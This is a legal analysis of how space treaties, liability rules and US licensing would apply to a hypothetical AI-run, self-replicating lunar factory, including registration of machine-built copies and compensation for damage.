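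The history supports the same conclusion. By the time negotiators chose the treaty's wording, COSPAR had already passed its 1964 resolutions and scientists were working on standards for sterilising space probes. That suggests the negotiators had microbes in mind, but it does not prove that they meant to exclude everything else. Since then, space agencies have applied the clause mainly through controls on microbes and organic material.

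This practice is weaker evidence than it looks. COSPAR gives scientific advice and cannot interpret the treaty for governments. States have never had to decide whether a runaway machine is contamination, because nobody has launched one. Their silence is stronger evidence that ordinary digging is not contamination, since spacecraft have drilled, scooped and crashed into other worlds for decades.

Article 7 of the Moon Agreement offers a possible middle position. It requires parties to prevent disruption of the Moon's environment, and lists harmful contamination through "extra-environmental matter" separately from other adverse changes. If harmful contamination means the same in Article IX, a machine from Earth could count as contamination because it is foreign matter. A copy made of lunar metal would be much harder to include, except for its imported chips, so the broad reading would cover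 the first factory better than the thousands of machines built after it.

Even if a tribunal accepted that uncontrolled machines were contamination, it would probably not ban the factory. Article IX prohibits only harmful contamination, and a system that stayed within its planned sites and stopped on command would be difficult to call harmful on that basis alone. State A would have to take appropriate measures before launch, much like the built-in limits that reasonable supervision under Article VI would already call for. If the tribunal rejected this broad reading of contamination, other states would have to rely on the duties of due regard and consultation.

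## Does the law cover machines built in space by other machines?

Planetary protection rules barely affect a copy made of lunar metal. The treaties on registration and liability may not cover it either, because they apply to launched objects. If the number of factories in the factory case doubles every year, other machines will have built 1,023 of the 1,024 that exist in year ten.

### The wording of the treaties

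No treaty fully defines a space object. The Liability Convention and the Registration Convention both provide that the term "includes component parts of a space object as well as its launch vehicle" and that vehicle's parts, but they don't define what makes something a space object. Hobe (2007), in *Spacecraft, Satellites and Space Objects*, explains that in practice the term means anything that somebody has launched, or tried to launch, into outer space. The conventions don't define component parts either, but according to Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, lawyers generally accept that the Liability Convention covers dead satellites and fragments.

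A state is a launching State if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility from which the object takes off. One launch can therefore have several launching States.

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* requires a launching State to register a space object when it "is launched into earth orbit or beyond". If there are several launching States, they choose which of them will register it. Only a launching State can be the State of registry. That State must tell the UN Secretary-General the names of the launching States, the object's designator, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its general function. It may add other information but need not report how many machines the object contains or whether the object can copy itself.

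Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty (text from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs), the state "on whose registry an object launched into outer space is carried" keeps jurisdiction and control over it. *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space* (Mineiro and Lal, 2014) explains that this makes the state's national law apply to the object. *Space Products and Space-Made Products* (Muzyka, 2023) compares a registered object to an extension of the state that stops at the object's physical limits. A state's jurisdiction over a registered factory would therefore not extend to the soil between two machines.

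Article VIII also protects ownership of launched objects, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body", while they are in space and after they return to Earth. Anyone who finds such an object outside its State of registry must return it to that State.

### Objects "constructed on a celestial body"

The best textual argument that the law already covers copies that machines build in space is the word "constructed" in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. But the article presents constructed objects as a kind of launched object, so the word helps very little if the law is read strictly to cover only objects that somebody literally launched. Under that reading, a base that astronauts bolt together from delivered parts would be covered, but a machine made from lunar soil would not.

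The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which brought together governments, companies and universities, seems to have understood "space object" to exclude machines made in space from space resources. Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted the group's 2019 proposals to a UN working group in *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024). The proposals define a space object as an object launched "from Earth", and call anything made in space wholly or partly from space resources a "space-made product". The group would have had little need for a separate category if it had thought that space objects already included such machines.

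A purposive reading extends the rules to machines that raise the problem the rules were written to address. Hobe reads "constructed" this way and counts objects built on a celestial body as space objects. The sentence on returning objects gives him some support, because it refers to "such objects", which include the constructed ones, and to the state on whose registry they appear. The drafters evidently thought that a state could register something built on the Moon, though they may have had only assembled bases in mind.

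Mineiro and Lal argue from the purpose of registration and liability rules, which is to make some state answerable for an object that could damage others. A satellite printed in orbit can do as much damage to another satellite as one launched from Earth. They see no need for new treatment of tools and spare parts that stay aboard a registered spacecraft, but they see strong reasons to apply the launching State rules to products deliberately released into space.

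The purposive reading is persuasive for jurisdiction and ownership, because a state can exercise jurisdiction over a machine and protect ownership of it wherever it was built. The reading is much weaker for registration and liability, because the treaties attach those duties to launching, and a machine that stays where it was built has not been launched.

It should not matter whether a person or a machine built the object. The Moon Agreement refers to "man-made" space objects, which might seem to exclude a robot built by another robot. Muzyka argues that the law should look to the origin of the whole line of machines, so if people built the first one, its descendants are of human origin too.

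### The factory case, generation by generation

The table assumes that States A and B agree to have State A register the original factory, and that the company's activities count as State A's own under the majority reading of Article VI.

| Machine | Reading | Space object? | Who must register it? | Jurisdiction and control under Article VIII | Launching States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched factory | Both | Yes | State A, by agreement with State B | State A | A and B |
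| Copy with some Earth-made parts | Strict | Only the parts from Earth | A or B, for the delivery that brought the parts | State of registry, over the parts | A and B, for the parts |
| | Purposive | Yes | Arguably A or B, because of the parts | State A | A and B, because of the parts |
| Copy made wholly of lunar material | Strict | No | Nobody | No state | None |
| | Purposive | Yes | Nobody, though A may choose to | State A, at least if it registers the copy | None |
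| Descendant sent to an asteroid | Strict | No | Nobody | No state | None |
| | Purposive | Yes | State A | State A | A |

State B is a launching State for the factory because the rocket leaves from its territory. State A's position is slightly less direct, because the company, not the government, buys the launch, and the Liability Convention does not mention private launches. Pedrazzi reports that most lawyers rely on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which attributes the company's launch to its national state. State C is not a launching State merely because its developer wrote the software, so it cannot be the State of registry, even if it is best able to supervise that software.

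These roles are hard to change later. If the company sold the factory to a firm in another country, States A and B would still be its launching States, as the International Institute of Space Law working group notes. The buyer's State could not become the State of registry under the convention unless it had also taken part in the launch.

**A copy with some Earth-made parts.** The chips and some other parts of this copy come from Earth. Under the rule on component parts, a part of a space object belongs to that object, but a machine does not become a space object just because it contains a launched part. On the strict reading, State A would have jurisdiction over the copy's computer but not its frame.

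The purposive reading avoids this split by treating the whole copy as a space object. In practice the difference may be small while the chips come from Earth, because State A can stop the machine if it can lawfully order the company to switch off the computer. Identifying the launching States would be harder. If some deliveries left from a third country, that country would be a launching State for those parts, and someone would need to know which chip arrived on which rocket.

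The company might argue instead that the copies are only extensions of the original factory. Muzyka describes a test for this in the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act of 2019, a bill that Congress never passed. An object made in space would count as a separate space object if it could operate without help from the object that made it, and as equipment of the original if it could not. A company that wanted to avoid registering new factories could connect a thousand of them to one power grid and claim that a single registration covered them all.

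State A should not accept that argument. The International Space Station partners register its modules separately, even though they depend on each other. A factory that digs, builds and makes other factories is more independent than any of those modules.

On the strict reading, a copy made wholly of lunar material has no State of registry and no launching State, and no state has Article VIII jurisdiction over it. Muzyka warns that poor supervision of manufacturing could produce such "no-man's space objects." He argues that unregistered products remain ordinary movable property, so the copy would still have an owner. State A would still be responsible under Article VI for what the company did with the copy, and could still give the company orders.

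A country harmed by this copy also could not rely on the Registration Convention's rule that states with tracking equipment must help identify a space object that has caused damage or may be hazardous. The company's suppliers might lose patent protection too. Muzyka points out that if a country's patent law reaches only registered space objects, somebody could use a patented invention in an unregistered machine without infringing. A developer in State C could then enforce its patents in the first factory but not in later copies.

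On the purposive reading, State A can fill part of the gap by registering the copy. State A would not be a "State of registry" as the Registration Convention defines the term, but Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty contains no such definition. Hobe adds that where no state has registered an object, jurisdiction depends on ownership, but he relies on the Moon Agreement, which few states have ratified. The Hague group's proposals would give a state jurisdiction over products made in space and used in mining for which that state is responsible. That would cover a copy that mines, but perhaps not a computing satellite that the copy builds.

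The lunar copy has no launching State under either reading. The Institute's working group expects that victims of an AI-run space object will always be able to find at least one launching State, most easily the State of registry. That holds for satellites launched from Earth but not for the lunar copy, because registering a machine does not make a State its launching State.

Letting each copy inherit its parent's launching States could close the gap. State B would then be a launching State for 16,384 factories by year fourteen because it had allowed one launch. In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) considers it unfair that a state might have to pay for an AI-run object only because it provided the launch site. An inheritance rule would make this far more unfair, and nothing in the treaties' wording supports such a rule.

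Suppose a machine built on the Moon by other machines, entirely from lunar material, leaves for an asteroid on a company's mass driver. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty concerns launching an object "into outer space, including the Moon". On a strict reading, nobody can launch an object into outer space from the Moon, because it is already there. The Registration Convention is more open, because a path to an asteroid fits the words "earth orbit or beyond".

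Mineiro and Lal support the wider view by pointing out that the United States has registered objects that astronauts released from the International Space Station. That suggests that a release in space can be a launch, and that the station is a "facility" from which a launch can take place. But those objects had all travelled up from Earth, so the United States may have registered them simply because a rocket had carried them into space.

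If the mass driver does launch the descendant, the nearest precedent is a private launch from a platform at sea, where there is also no territorial state. Pedrazzi notes that a few authors think the Liability Convention does not cover such launches. The prevailing view is that Article VI makes the company's national state the one "which launches". By the same reasoning, State A is the launching State for the departure from the Moon. State B is not, because it supplied neither the territory nor the facility. On the narrow reading of Article VI, the descendant might have no launching State.

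The purposive reading therefore oddly requires State A to register a descendant that flies to an asteroid, but not an identical machine that stays in its crater. Any copies the descendant makes on the asteroid are again machines that nobody has launched. Open Lunar's *A Lunar Registry of Missions, Objects, and Activities* would remove the doubt about whether the descendant's departure counts as a launch, since its proposed registry would include things launched "into or from outer space".

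### When the software orders the launch

The factory's software might also order launches from Earth, for instance when the factory runs short of chips. The Institute's working group imagines an AI that decides an operator needs a new satellite, has it built, chooses the launch date and signs the purchase order. This raises the question of which state, if any, has procured the launch.

The conventions do not define "procure". Writers have suggested that the state that procures a launch is the one that finances, requests or benefits from it, or the one whose nationals order or pay for it. The working group's report also quotes two statements from the negotiations on the Liability Convention. The United States proposed counting a state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took "actively" to mean joining in the decision to launch, through agreement or consultation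 with the launching state, and "substantially" to mean taking part in a substantial part of the project. Making a space object, or giving technical help with making or planning it, would not be enough.

Under Japan's explanation, State C probably does not procure a launch just because its developer supplied the AI. Supplying the AI is technical help, even if the software later chooses launch dates. State C would have a closer connection if the developer's staff reviewed and approved each launch, but the staff would also need a substantial role in the project for State C to count as procuring the launches.

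State A's position is more difficult. Its government may not have consulted anybody about an order that software placed overnight, so a literal reading of Japan's test might exclude State A. But the same would be true if the company's human managers had placed the order without telling the government, so the problem comes from private buyers, not from AI. The usual answer is again to attribute the purchase to State A through Article VI. The order is the company's because the company gave the software a budget and authority to sign contracts.

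The two statements are useful but not decisive, because they record what two delegations wanted "procure" to mean, and the final text contains neither explanation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers may use negotiating records to interpret wording that is still ambiguous after they have read it in context, as "procure" is. The working group advises states to settle the question for AI in their own legislation.

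For a launch from Earth, the answer only affects whether State A is also a launching State, because State B is one regardless of who placed the order. A launch by a mass driver on the Moon has no equivalent of State B, so it has a launching State only if the software's decision is treated as the act of a company that still runs it.

### Does using AI breach the duty to retain control?

Article VIII provides that the State of registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control". Long, in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, reads this as an obligation, and asks whether a state gives up control when it relies on software that learns and acts without approval. He compares this to driverless cars, for which some American jurisdictions were considering laws requiring that a person be able to override the software. On his argument, a state that suffered damage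 could complain that the State of registry had failed to control its machine, even if nobody could attribute the machine's decision to the State of registry.

Long thinks states could easily escape this complaint by no longer registering intelligent space objects, because he believes registration is optional. But it is mandatory for parties to the Registration Convention, under which a launching State "shall register" its objects. He is closer to right about other states, because the Outer Space Treaty refers to registers without expressly requiring anyone to keep one.

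The stronger objection is that "retain" suggests a state keeps the legal authority it already had, so nobody can claim that the authority ended when the object left Earth. The rule on ownership works the same way. If "control" meant the ability to steer an object at all times, every dead satellite would put its State of registry in breach, and governments do not treat dead satellites that way. Letting the factory's AI choose where to dig therefore does not breach Article VIII.

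Long's argument is stronger for a machine designed to ignore its operator. Article VIII refers to "control" as well as "jurisdiction", and a state can hardly claim to have retained control if it approved a factory that nobody could command. But Article VI already requires continuing supervision of the company's activity, whether or not a machine is registered, so Article VIII adds little for the original factory. On the strict reading, it adds nothing for copies made of lunar material, because they are not launched objects that a state has registered.

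### What states have done so far

There is very little state practice on machines built in space. In 2014 Mineiro and Lal knew of no case in which a state had registered an object manufactured in space. The American bill of 2019 would have settled the question only for the United States. Luxembourg and the Netherlands have recommended the Hague group's proposals only as a useful basis for discussion, so their submission is weak evidence of what they think the law already requires.

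State A could act alone by entering each copy in its national register. Muzyka thinks other states would then have few ways to object, but he warns that states outside the Artemis Accords might refuse to give the entry the same effect as an ordinary registration. State A could register every copy only if it knew about them all. He suggests that states require authorization before anyone makes components for space objects in space, and a report afterwards.

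Registering every factory would strain the present system. According to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), operators had launched almost 17,000 satellites by late 2023, and states had registered 15,550 of them. UNOOSA received just over 2,050 registrations in 2022. If the factories doubled every year, starting from one, the company would add 2,048 in year twelve, and by year fourteen it would have more factories than states had registered satellites.

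The study covered 46 countries and the European Space Agency and found that states already differ in how they decide which of them should register an object. Its foreword lists space mining among the activities that registration must keep pace with. The Registration Convention has 76 parties, and it allows for a review conference if a third of them (26) request one and a majority (39) agree. The conference would have to take account of technological developments, including new ways of identifying space objects.

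## Who pays if an autonomous machine causes damage?

A register can help a country find out whose machine has harmed it. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching States liable to pay compensation for damage their space objects cause, including objects that private companies run. It applies one of two standards of liability, depending on where the damage happens.

### Absolute liability on Earth, fault in space

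The launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the space object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The State's only defence is to prove that the claimant, or someone the claimant represents, contributed to the damage through gross negligence or intent. Pedrazzi notes that the State loses this defence if the damage came from activities that broke international law. State A might therefore lose the defence by licensing a factory that it had no means of supervising.

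For damage away from the Earth's surface to another state's space object, or to people or property on board, a launching State pays only if the damage is due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". *Whose Fault Is It?* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2020) attributes the difference from the rule for damage on the ground to the risks each side has accepted. People on the ground take no part in spaceflight, but two space operators have taken similar risks, so the loss should fall on the one that behaved badly.

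If there are several launching States, each is liable for the full compensation. Suppose a rocket carrying chips to the factory crashes on a town in State E. State E could claim the full amount from State B, which would then have to recover a share from State A. The two can agree on their shares in advance, but their agreement does not limit what State E can claim from either.

Only states can bring claims under the convention. If the victim's own state does not bring one, the state where the damage happened or where the victim lives permanently may do so. The claiming state has a year from the damage, or from identifying the launching State, to present the claim through diplomatic channels. If a year of negotiation fails to settle it, either side can call for a three-member Claims Commission, with one member from each side and a chair they choose together. The commission's award is binding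 only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise they must consider it in good faith. Compensation has no upper limit and should put the victim back where it would have been without the damage.

### What counts as damage?

The convention defines damage as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. The property may belong to a state, a person, a company or an international organisation. According to Pedrazzi, the drafters mainly had in mind the physical effects of an impact, or contamination after one. Lawyers disagree about whether harm from radio waves counts.

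Nobody owns an unmined asteroid, so a company that turns one into machines has not damaged anyone's property. A country that hoped to mine lunar ice in thirty years also loses no property if the ice is gone by then. A lost opportunity might count as damage when it results from physical damage. If the factory wrecked State D's prospecting robot, State D could ask for the value of the unfinished survey as well as the robot, although Li reports that lawyers disagree about such indirect losses.

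| Event in the factory case | Does the convention cover it? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A supply rocket from Earth crashes on a town | Yes | Absolute |
| A satellite made on the Moon falls on a town | Only if it counts as a space object and its departure from the Moon counts as a launch | Absolute |
| The original factory digs through State D's instruments | Yes | Fault |
| Vibration spoils the instruments' readings but leaves them intact | Probably not | None |
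| A copy made wholly of lunar material digs through the instruments | No, because the copy has no launching State | None |
| The copies use up an asteroid or every good ice site | No | None |

The second row is the most surprising. The drafters wanted above all to protect people on the ground, but on the strict reading those people would lose that protection if the falling satellite came from a lunar factory.

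The convention also does not cover a launching State's own nationals, or foreigners who take part in operating the space object. In space, its fault rule protects people on board a space object but not an astronaut walking outside. IISL's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI in Space* (2025) points out that Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty is broader and would cover the astronaut. But that treaty has no claims procedure.

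### Cosmos 954

By Li's count, the only formal claim under the convention up to November 2024 concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that the reactor's design ensured its complete destruction on re-entry and that any pollution would be insignificant, but searchers then found fragments radioactive enough to kill.

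*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), available on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, gives the costs in Canadian dollars.

| Phase of the clean-up | Spent | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

*After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and asked for no interest. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent. The two governments signed the settlement on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash.

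The settlement contains no admission of liability and does not resolve whether contamination counts as property damage. The debris had hit nobody and broken nothing, so Canada had argued that land was damaged property if contamination made it unfit for use. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space that include the costs of search, recovery and clean-up in compensation. The principles do not bind states, but they support Canada's argument.

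### The Iridium–Cosmos collision

On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision destroyed both and left more than 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Neither government made a formal claim.

Either side would have had trouble proving fault. No binding rule required Russia to remove its dead satellite from a busy orbit, or Iridium to check for collisions or avoid them, although Iridium could have moved its satellite. Ignoring a warning is not necessarily careless either, since 99 percent of collision warnings were still false alarms in 2019, according to Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*. Russia was also a launching State of both satellites, because Iridium 33 had gone up on a Russian rocket from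 Baikonur. The fault rule assumes that the two objects have different launching States.

Compensation seems easier to obtain under absolute liability than under fault liability, though the evidence is only two cases. Under absolute liability, Canada and the Soviet Union could negotiate the amount without settling who was at fault. A collision that destroyed a working satellite, where fault liability applied, led to no claim. The factory would mostly operate in space, where fault liability applies.

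### Whose conduct is at issue?

Suppose again that the original factory's AI digs through State D's instruments without being told to. Chatzipanagiotis takes the "person" whose fault matters to be the company or agency that runs the machine, and fault to be what people did or failed to do in launching and operating it. On this reading, a tribunal would ask whether the company and State A's regulator gave the software the location of the instruments, tested how it chose sites and kept someone able to stop it.

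He lists other possible sources of fault, including poor training data, missed updates, unclear instructions and a system that handles emergencies badly. This answers one of Li's worries, that nobody can tell which of several AI systems working together erred. If one company runs them all, State D need not identify the program that erred if it can show that the company deployed them carelessly.

The convention is harder to apply to the developer in State C. If the developer trained the model carelessly and left a flaw that no reasonable test by the company would have revealed, the company and State A's regulator would have done nothing wrong. Since State C is not a launching State, State D would then recover nothing under the convention unless a tribunal treated the developer's work as part of State A's own space activity.

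The IISL group recommends that the operator be liable for damage during a mission, because it controls the spacecraft, and that contracts make developers liable for design defects. But some of the commercial AI contracts the group quotes exclude the supplier's liability for its software's output. If State A made the company repay a claim, the company might already have signed away its right to recover the money from the developer.

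### What standard of care applies?

The convention does not define fault. Chatzipanagiotis would judge it by what a reasonable state or operator would have done, starting with binding rules such as the duty of due regard. Guidelines, technical standards and industry practice would supply the details, though he warns that competition can push industry practice below a safe level. In *Space Liability*, a set of short essays by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, Gabriele Redigonda suggests using the UN's 2019 sustainability guidelines this way, with satellite-tracking data as evidence of whether a state followed them.

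A careful human operator can serve as a minimum standard. Chatzipanagiotis would find fault if an AI causes damage that a reasonable person running an ordinary machine would very probably have avoided. This standard works for the instruments, since a person with a map would have steered around them. It doesn't help with tasks no person could do, such as coordinating a thousand factories at once, and for many other tasks it would be too low for software that outperforms people.

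Two autonomous systems can also collide with each other. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) describes a close approach in 2021 between a SpaceX Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite. Both companies' automated systems detected the danger, and the argument afterwards was about how such systems should communicate. If both satellites had moved in the same direction and collided, each company could have shown that its software reacted to the threat. A tribunal could hardly assign fault without a rule on which satellite should give way.

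There is also some doubt about who has to prove fault. The IISL group places the burden on the claimant, because the convention does not shift it to the defendant. State D would then have to prove carelessness from records that the company holds. But Chatzipanagiotis says the duty of due regard requires a state to prove that it did everything possible to prevent the harm. If a tribunal measured fault by due regard and accepted that description, State A would have to produce the factory's logs or lose. The convention's wording better supports the group's view.

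### Does unforeseeable behaviour break the chain?

Someone claiming for damage in space must also show that the fault caused it. The careless act must have been a necessary part of the events that led to the damage, and the damage must have been a reasonably foreseeable result, not too remote from the act. Chatzipanagiotis thinks that claims over self-learning systems will often fail on foreseeability, because neither the state nor the company can predict what such a system will decide.

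The answer depends on how precisely the damage must have been foreseeable. Nobody may have predicted that the AI would cross a particular ridge and destroy a seismometer, but anyone could predict that a digging machine free to choose its own sites might dig in the wrong place. Courts in many countries ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a tribunal could do the same here. The operator's ignorance of what the machine would do would then count against the operator, because it is careless to release an unpredictable machine without a boundary it cannot cross. No tribunal has yet applied the convention this way.

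The argument would still fail for a kind of harm that no careful person had imagined. The argument also does not matter for damage on Earth, where the claimant only has to show that the space object caused the damage.

### Is there a liability gap?

Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, argue that the loss of human control could mean that nobody is liable for some damage. They look for remedies in an amended convention, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and general principles of international law. They are concerned with damage in space. In a passage Li quotes, they see no particular difficulty with absolute liability, which applies however autonomous the object is.

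Graham and colleagues also find the convention unclear on causation and fault when AI is involved. They consider a proposal that launching States supervise every intelligent object they launch and take diligent steps to prevent damage. They expect some governments to resist, because a State could have to pay for damage caused by a badly designed AI that another launching State chose. One possible solution is an additional treaty, called a protocol, that defines terms such as "fault" and "damage".

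The gap is real but narrower than these accounts suggest. Many machine mistakes that look unforeseeable involve somebody's decision to deploy the machine without enough testing or supervision. Three cases remain: a hidden flaw that a foreign developer caused, a harm that no careful person could have imagined, and damage by a machine that has no launching State. Only the first two relate to AI, since the third would arise even if people controlled every copy by radio.

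### Li's three reforms

Alex Li, whose article in the *UC Irvine Law Review* is the most detailed plan for adapting the convention to AI, proposes three changes.

Li would **widen the definition of launching State** to include states that procure or control the AI running a space object, and would also make private companies directly liable. State D could then claim against State C for damage caused by the developer's hidden flaw, which would close the first of the three gaps. The wider definition might also cover copies that the factory makes on the Moon, though Li does not discuss this. Control of the AI, unlike a launch, continues after the factory reaches the Moon. If a copy made of lunar material counts as a space object, State A could become its launching State because a company in State A controls its software.

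The wider definition could make State C liable for all the damage from a crash on Earth because its developer once sold a general-purpose model, so the test of control would have to exclude developers that can no longer change the software. State C's own citizens might also lose the convention's protection, which does not extend to nationals of a launching State. Li recognises that having more launching States makes this exclusion of nationals more likely to apply, but does not apply the point to his own reform.

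Making companies directly liable would take more than a new definition. He cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a precedent, since it bars companies from claiming parts of the deep seabed. A duty to pay compensation is much more complicated than that ban, because it would need a forum where a company could defend itself and a way to collect from it.

Graham and colleagues discuss a way to establish liability without amending the treaties. If nobody could remove the AI without seriously damaging the spacecraft, the software might count as a space object, and a state that procured it would then be a launching State. They acknowledge that most lawyers take "object" to mean something physical.

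Under Li's second proposed reform, a launching State would be absolutely liable for damage on Earth only if it had not properly certified the AI. If it had, the victim would have to prove fault. Li argues that governments have less control over machines that decide for themselves, and that information about accidents is easier to find than it was in 1972. He would make the change only once states had accepted common certification standards.

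This reform would leave people on the ground worse off. If a satellite from the factory fell on State E, State E would have to challenge State A's certificate or prove carelessness in software written in State C. If the reform had applied to the Cosmos 954 case, the Soviet Union could have relied on its assurance that the reactor would burn up, and Canada would have had to investigate a secret military satellite. Lack of control is also a poor reason to relax the rule. Pedrazzi explains absolute liability as a fair way to share the damage from activities that are useful but dangerous. A machine that its operator cannot predict is more dangerous, and the people beneath it still have no say in its use.

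**Standards of care for AI.** The third reform would supply the missing definition of fault. States would classify systems by autonomy and set stricter safety requirements for those with less human control. After an accident, a tribunal would ask whether the system's design, programming or operation had failed to meet those requirements.

A safety standard is the most useful of the three for the factory case, and the easiest to achieve. If it required exclusion zones around other countries' equipment, State D could win by showing that the company had not set one. Chatzipanagiotis considers new binding rules unrealistic and recommends international safety standards that specify results and leave the engineering to the operator. Even non-binding standards could help a tribunal decide what was reasonable.

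A scale of autonomy would still not account for the factory's unusual ability to copy itself, because one factory and 16,384 identical ones would have the same rating. The standards would also have to cover how many copies a system may make before people check it, and whether an order to stop reaches every copy.

### Does paying afterwards deter a growing system?

Liability can also prevent harm, because a state that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care. Graham and colleagues think that the convention's unlimited liability encourages governments to pass national space laws. State B could have to pay for all the damage from a crash on Earth, so it has good reason to examine the factory's cargo flights before allowing a launch.

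The incentive is weaker in space. Suppose, using invented figures, that each factory earns $5 million a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of destroying a $200 million lander. The expected compensation is $200,000 per factory, or 4 percent of its earnings. With 1,024 factories, the company would destroy about one lander a year. With 16,384, it would destroy about sixteen and pay about $3.3 billion, but it would earn about $82 billion, so the share would still be 4 percent. Liability alone would never give the company a reason to stop doubling the number of factories. If only a quarter of the victims could prove fault, the share would fall to 1 percent.

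An economist might accept this result if the company paid for all the harm it did, but the convention does not cover the loss of sites and materials that others might have used, which is the harm most closely tied to doubling. As the factories needed fewer parts from Earth, more of their accidents would also fall outside the convention.

Compensation also arrives late. Suppose the original factory destroys State D's instruments in year ten, when there are 1,024 factories. State D takes a year to present its claim, negotiations take another, and the Claims Commission takes the year the convention normally allows. By the time of the award, there would be 8,192 factories. Even if the award led the company to change its methods, seven-eighths of those factories would have been built after the accident.

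Insurance could make the operator pay some of that cost earlier, because an insurer sets its price before the damage happens and could charge more for each new generation. This works only if the operator has to buy insurance. Chatzipanagiotis expects gaps in the convention to be filled largely by first-party insurance, in which the potential victim insures its own equipment. State D would then be compensated, but the factory's owner would pay nothing and have no new reason to be careful. In the *Space Liability* essays, Lulu Makapela asks how much liability a state can afford to carry, and warns that the cost of insurance can keep newcomers from developing countries out of space.

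Even a fast and generous award would provide only money, because the convention gives the commission no power to order a halt. To seek a halt, State D would need a separate claim that State A had breached a treaty duty, such as due regard.

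## Can licensing authorities stop or supervise such a mission?

A licensing authority can refuse a mission before it harms anyone, which no Claims Commission can do. American authorities matter most for the factory case, because most companies planning lunar industry are American. They can block a launch from the United States and withhold permission to use radio. None of them has clear power over what a private factory does once it is working on the Moon.

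### Three American licences

Space Services Inc. had to deal with more than 20 federal agencies before it could launch its Conestoga rocket in 1982, according to the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce's Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. In 1984, Congress put one department in charge of commercial launches. Three agencies now do most of the regulating.

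The FAA, which reviewed Beresheet, licenses launches, re-entries and spaceports. It also reviews each payload for dangers to public safety, property, national security, foreign policy and the country's international obligations. It could block the factory's launch at this point. But the review depends on an FAA-licensed launch, and an American company that buys a launch abroad from a foreign operator does not need that licence, so the FAA might never examine its factory. American law also defines a launch as one "from Earth", so the factory could use an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to send copies of itself to asteroids without a launch licence.

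The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private radio use and treats a satellite that communicates by radio as a station located in space. It uses this power to impose rules on debris. In 2022 it cut the time some operators have to remove dead satellites from low orbits from 25 years to five, according to the national security magazine War on the Rocks. Because the licence covers radio use, a satellite made on the Moon would need permission to communicate with an American ground station, just like one made in Texas. Radio licensing therefore handles machines built by other machines better than the registration and liability treaties do. However, the FCC regulates the radio link with Earth but not digging, and machines that communicated with each other by laser or cable would not be using radio.

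The Commerce Department licenses private remote sensing. The law defines this as collecting data from Earth orbit that can be processed into images of the Earth's surface, so it doesn't cover a lunar factory's cameras pointed at the ground in front of it.

None of the three licences covers mining, manufacturing or self-replication. *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), the Office of Space Commerce's March proposal for filling this gap, acknowledges that lunar operations and manufacturing in space "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". If the United States were only State B in the factory case, the FAA could still review the factory before launch. If it were only State C, no American space licence would apply to the AI developer, although export controls might.

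In 2015 Congress asked the White House for a solution to this gap, and in 2016 the White House proposed a new authorization process under the Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA. The House preferred the Commerce Department and passed a bill in 2018 to give it the role, but the bill did not become law. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed splitting the work between the two departments, the same day a House committee was due to consider a rival bill. Congress adopted neither. The rival bill defined a space object as one "launched from Earth", so it would not have covered copies made of lunar material.

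### The Space Commerce Certification, step by step

In Executive Order 14335 of August 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing activities that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. The department proposed a voluntary certificate that companies may seek for each mission.

Any American entity can apply for a certificate free of charge. The application must name the US nationals responsible, give the date and place of launch, describe the spacecraft's physical form and composition, and state where and when the operations will happen and when they will end. The applicant must also sign statements that the spacecraft is not a weapon and that the applicant will comply with the certificate's requirements.

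The Office of Space Commerce sends each certificate application to other agencies, including the State Department, the Department of War, NASA, the FAA and the FCC. They have 30 days to respond and can request up to two 30-day extensions. An agency that wants a certificate refused or conditions attached must explain in writing why the risk is "specific and compelling" and why its remedy would work. Generalized concerns alone cannot block a certificate. The agency must also show that the government cannot already deal with the risk and that nothing less restrictive would be enough.

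The Secretary of Commerce must approve the application within 120 days unless one of four grounds for refusal applies. The Secretary can refuse if the applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments. The other three grounds are that the mission is likely to harm national security, to breach international obligations or damage foreign relations, or to endanger the public or other space operations, and they apply only if imposing conditions could not adequately reduce the risk. If agencies disagree, the Secretary can extend the deadline to 180 days, and the President settles any dispute that the department heads cannot.

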